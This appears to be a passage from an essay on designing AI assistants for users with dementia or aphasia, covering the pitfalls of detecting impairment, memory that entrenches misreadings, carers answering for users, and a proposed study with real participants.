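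If the assistant knew that Joan had dementia, it could treat her "yes" with more caution. It could try to infer this from her typing, but people also leave words out when they are in a hurry, writing in a second language, typing with one hand or dictating to a bad speech recogniser. Arumugam and colleagues note that most computer research on cognitive impairment has tried to detect it from the way patients speak, and a short typed message contains much less information than a voice recording.

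Even a good detector would usually be wrong about the people it flagged. If 20 of every 1,000 users have a serious impairment, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 16 people who are impaired and 49 who aren't, so three-quarters of its flags are wrong. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when the condition is uncommon among users. A person might reasonably be upset to learn that a chatbot had labeled them as having dementia without telling them, whether or not the label was right. They might be more upset if the label reached an employer or an insurer.

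The assistant mostly doesn't need a diagnosis. Joan's message is unclear and a mistake could be serious, which is enough reason to ask what she means, whoever wrote it. It can then adapt to how she replies. Luo and colleagues built a system that guesses which of six kinds of user it is dealing with, such as vague or contradictory, but not why the user is that way. With the small Qwen model, the full system chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 81.5% without that part. The difference was largest with contradictory users, at 92% against 72%. With precise users, the system did slightly better without it.

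That is some evidence that watching how people reply can replace guessing at their condition, but the users were again simulated. People who want more help should also be able to say so. Someone who tells the assistant "I have aphasia, use pictures" has chosen to share that information, and it is better than anything a detector could provide.

This approach will fail some people, because a user who always gives clear, confident but mistaken answers will look like a precise user. The assistant can catch some of these mistakes by being careful with dangerous requests from everyone, but it will miss others, and I expect nobody will notice those for a while.

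### When the assistant remembers a mistake

Memory should help Joan. If the assistant remembers that she chose the bags last month, it can list them first, or skip the question when little is at stake. OpenAI's new guidance on context covers this kind of inference. KIberblick considers it the most interesting part of the update for teams that use ChatGPT's memory.

But the assistant may have remembered a mistake. Suppose it was 70% sure the first time that "the blue ones" were tablets, ordered them, and heard no complaint from Joan. If it treats her silence as evidence that favours tablets by two to one, three orders without a complaint will raise its confidence from 70% to 95%. Joan may have said nothing because she didn't notice, or because she put the boxes in a drawer and forgot about them. At 95%, the assistant would ask only about the most dangerous orders.

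As with the carers' notes on Elsie, the assistant should store what Joan typed and tapped separately from what it took her to mean. Storing "Joan calls her tablets the blue ones" as a memory is risky, particularly if it was a guess she never confirmed. The assistant shouldn't count silence as confirmation, and should ask again from time to time even when her meaning seems clear. Joan should be able to see and delete what it has stored, though she may not remember that the list exists.

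It is unclear how often stored memories entrench a misreading in practice, or whether storing the evidence separately would prevent this. Weinberg found that a model trained on his own messages kept steering his conversations back to familiar topics, which at least suggests the worry is realistic. He could see this happening and ignore the suggestions.

### When a carer does the explaining

Joan's son Peter visits, reads her message over her shoulder and types "she means her tablets". He may be right, and he knows more about her medicines than the assistant does. But if the assistant can't tell who is typing, it will record his guess as her confirmation.

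Relatives can also hold information back. In Breithaupt and colleagues' trial, some companions went along with the patient's account even though they seemed to disagree with it, then told the specialist something different. Some explained to the researchers that they hadn't wanted to upset the patient for the sake of an interview that wouldn't be used in treatment. The team plans to interview patients and companions separately by telephone.

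An assistant at home could do something similar. It could ask Joan first, then let Peter add what he knows under his own name. If their versions differ, it could keep both, following Joan's for a shopping list but sending both to the pharmacist for medication. Separate logins would help it tell Joan and Peter apart, but Peter could still pick up his mother's tablet and tap the button for her, and no design can entirely prevent that. Separating the interviews is sensible, but Breithaupt and colleagues haven't yet shown that it produces more accurate answers.

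### A test with real users

Researchers could answer several of these questions with one message-passing test. They would give each participant with dementia or aphasia an empty packet and a photograph of the person to tell about it, and leave both in view so that forgetting didn't affect the result. The assistant would have no access to either. Participants would use three versions of the assistant: one that acts on its best guess, one that asks open questions, and one that offers two choices and "Something else".

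The researchers would count correct messages, wrong messages, and people who gave up, because counting only wrong messages would favor an assistant that never sends anything. Some packets should hold things that few people run out of, so that guessing isn't enough. In some trials, a relative who hadn't seen the packet could sit beside the participant and help, which would show how often the assistant sends the relative's guess.
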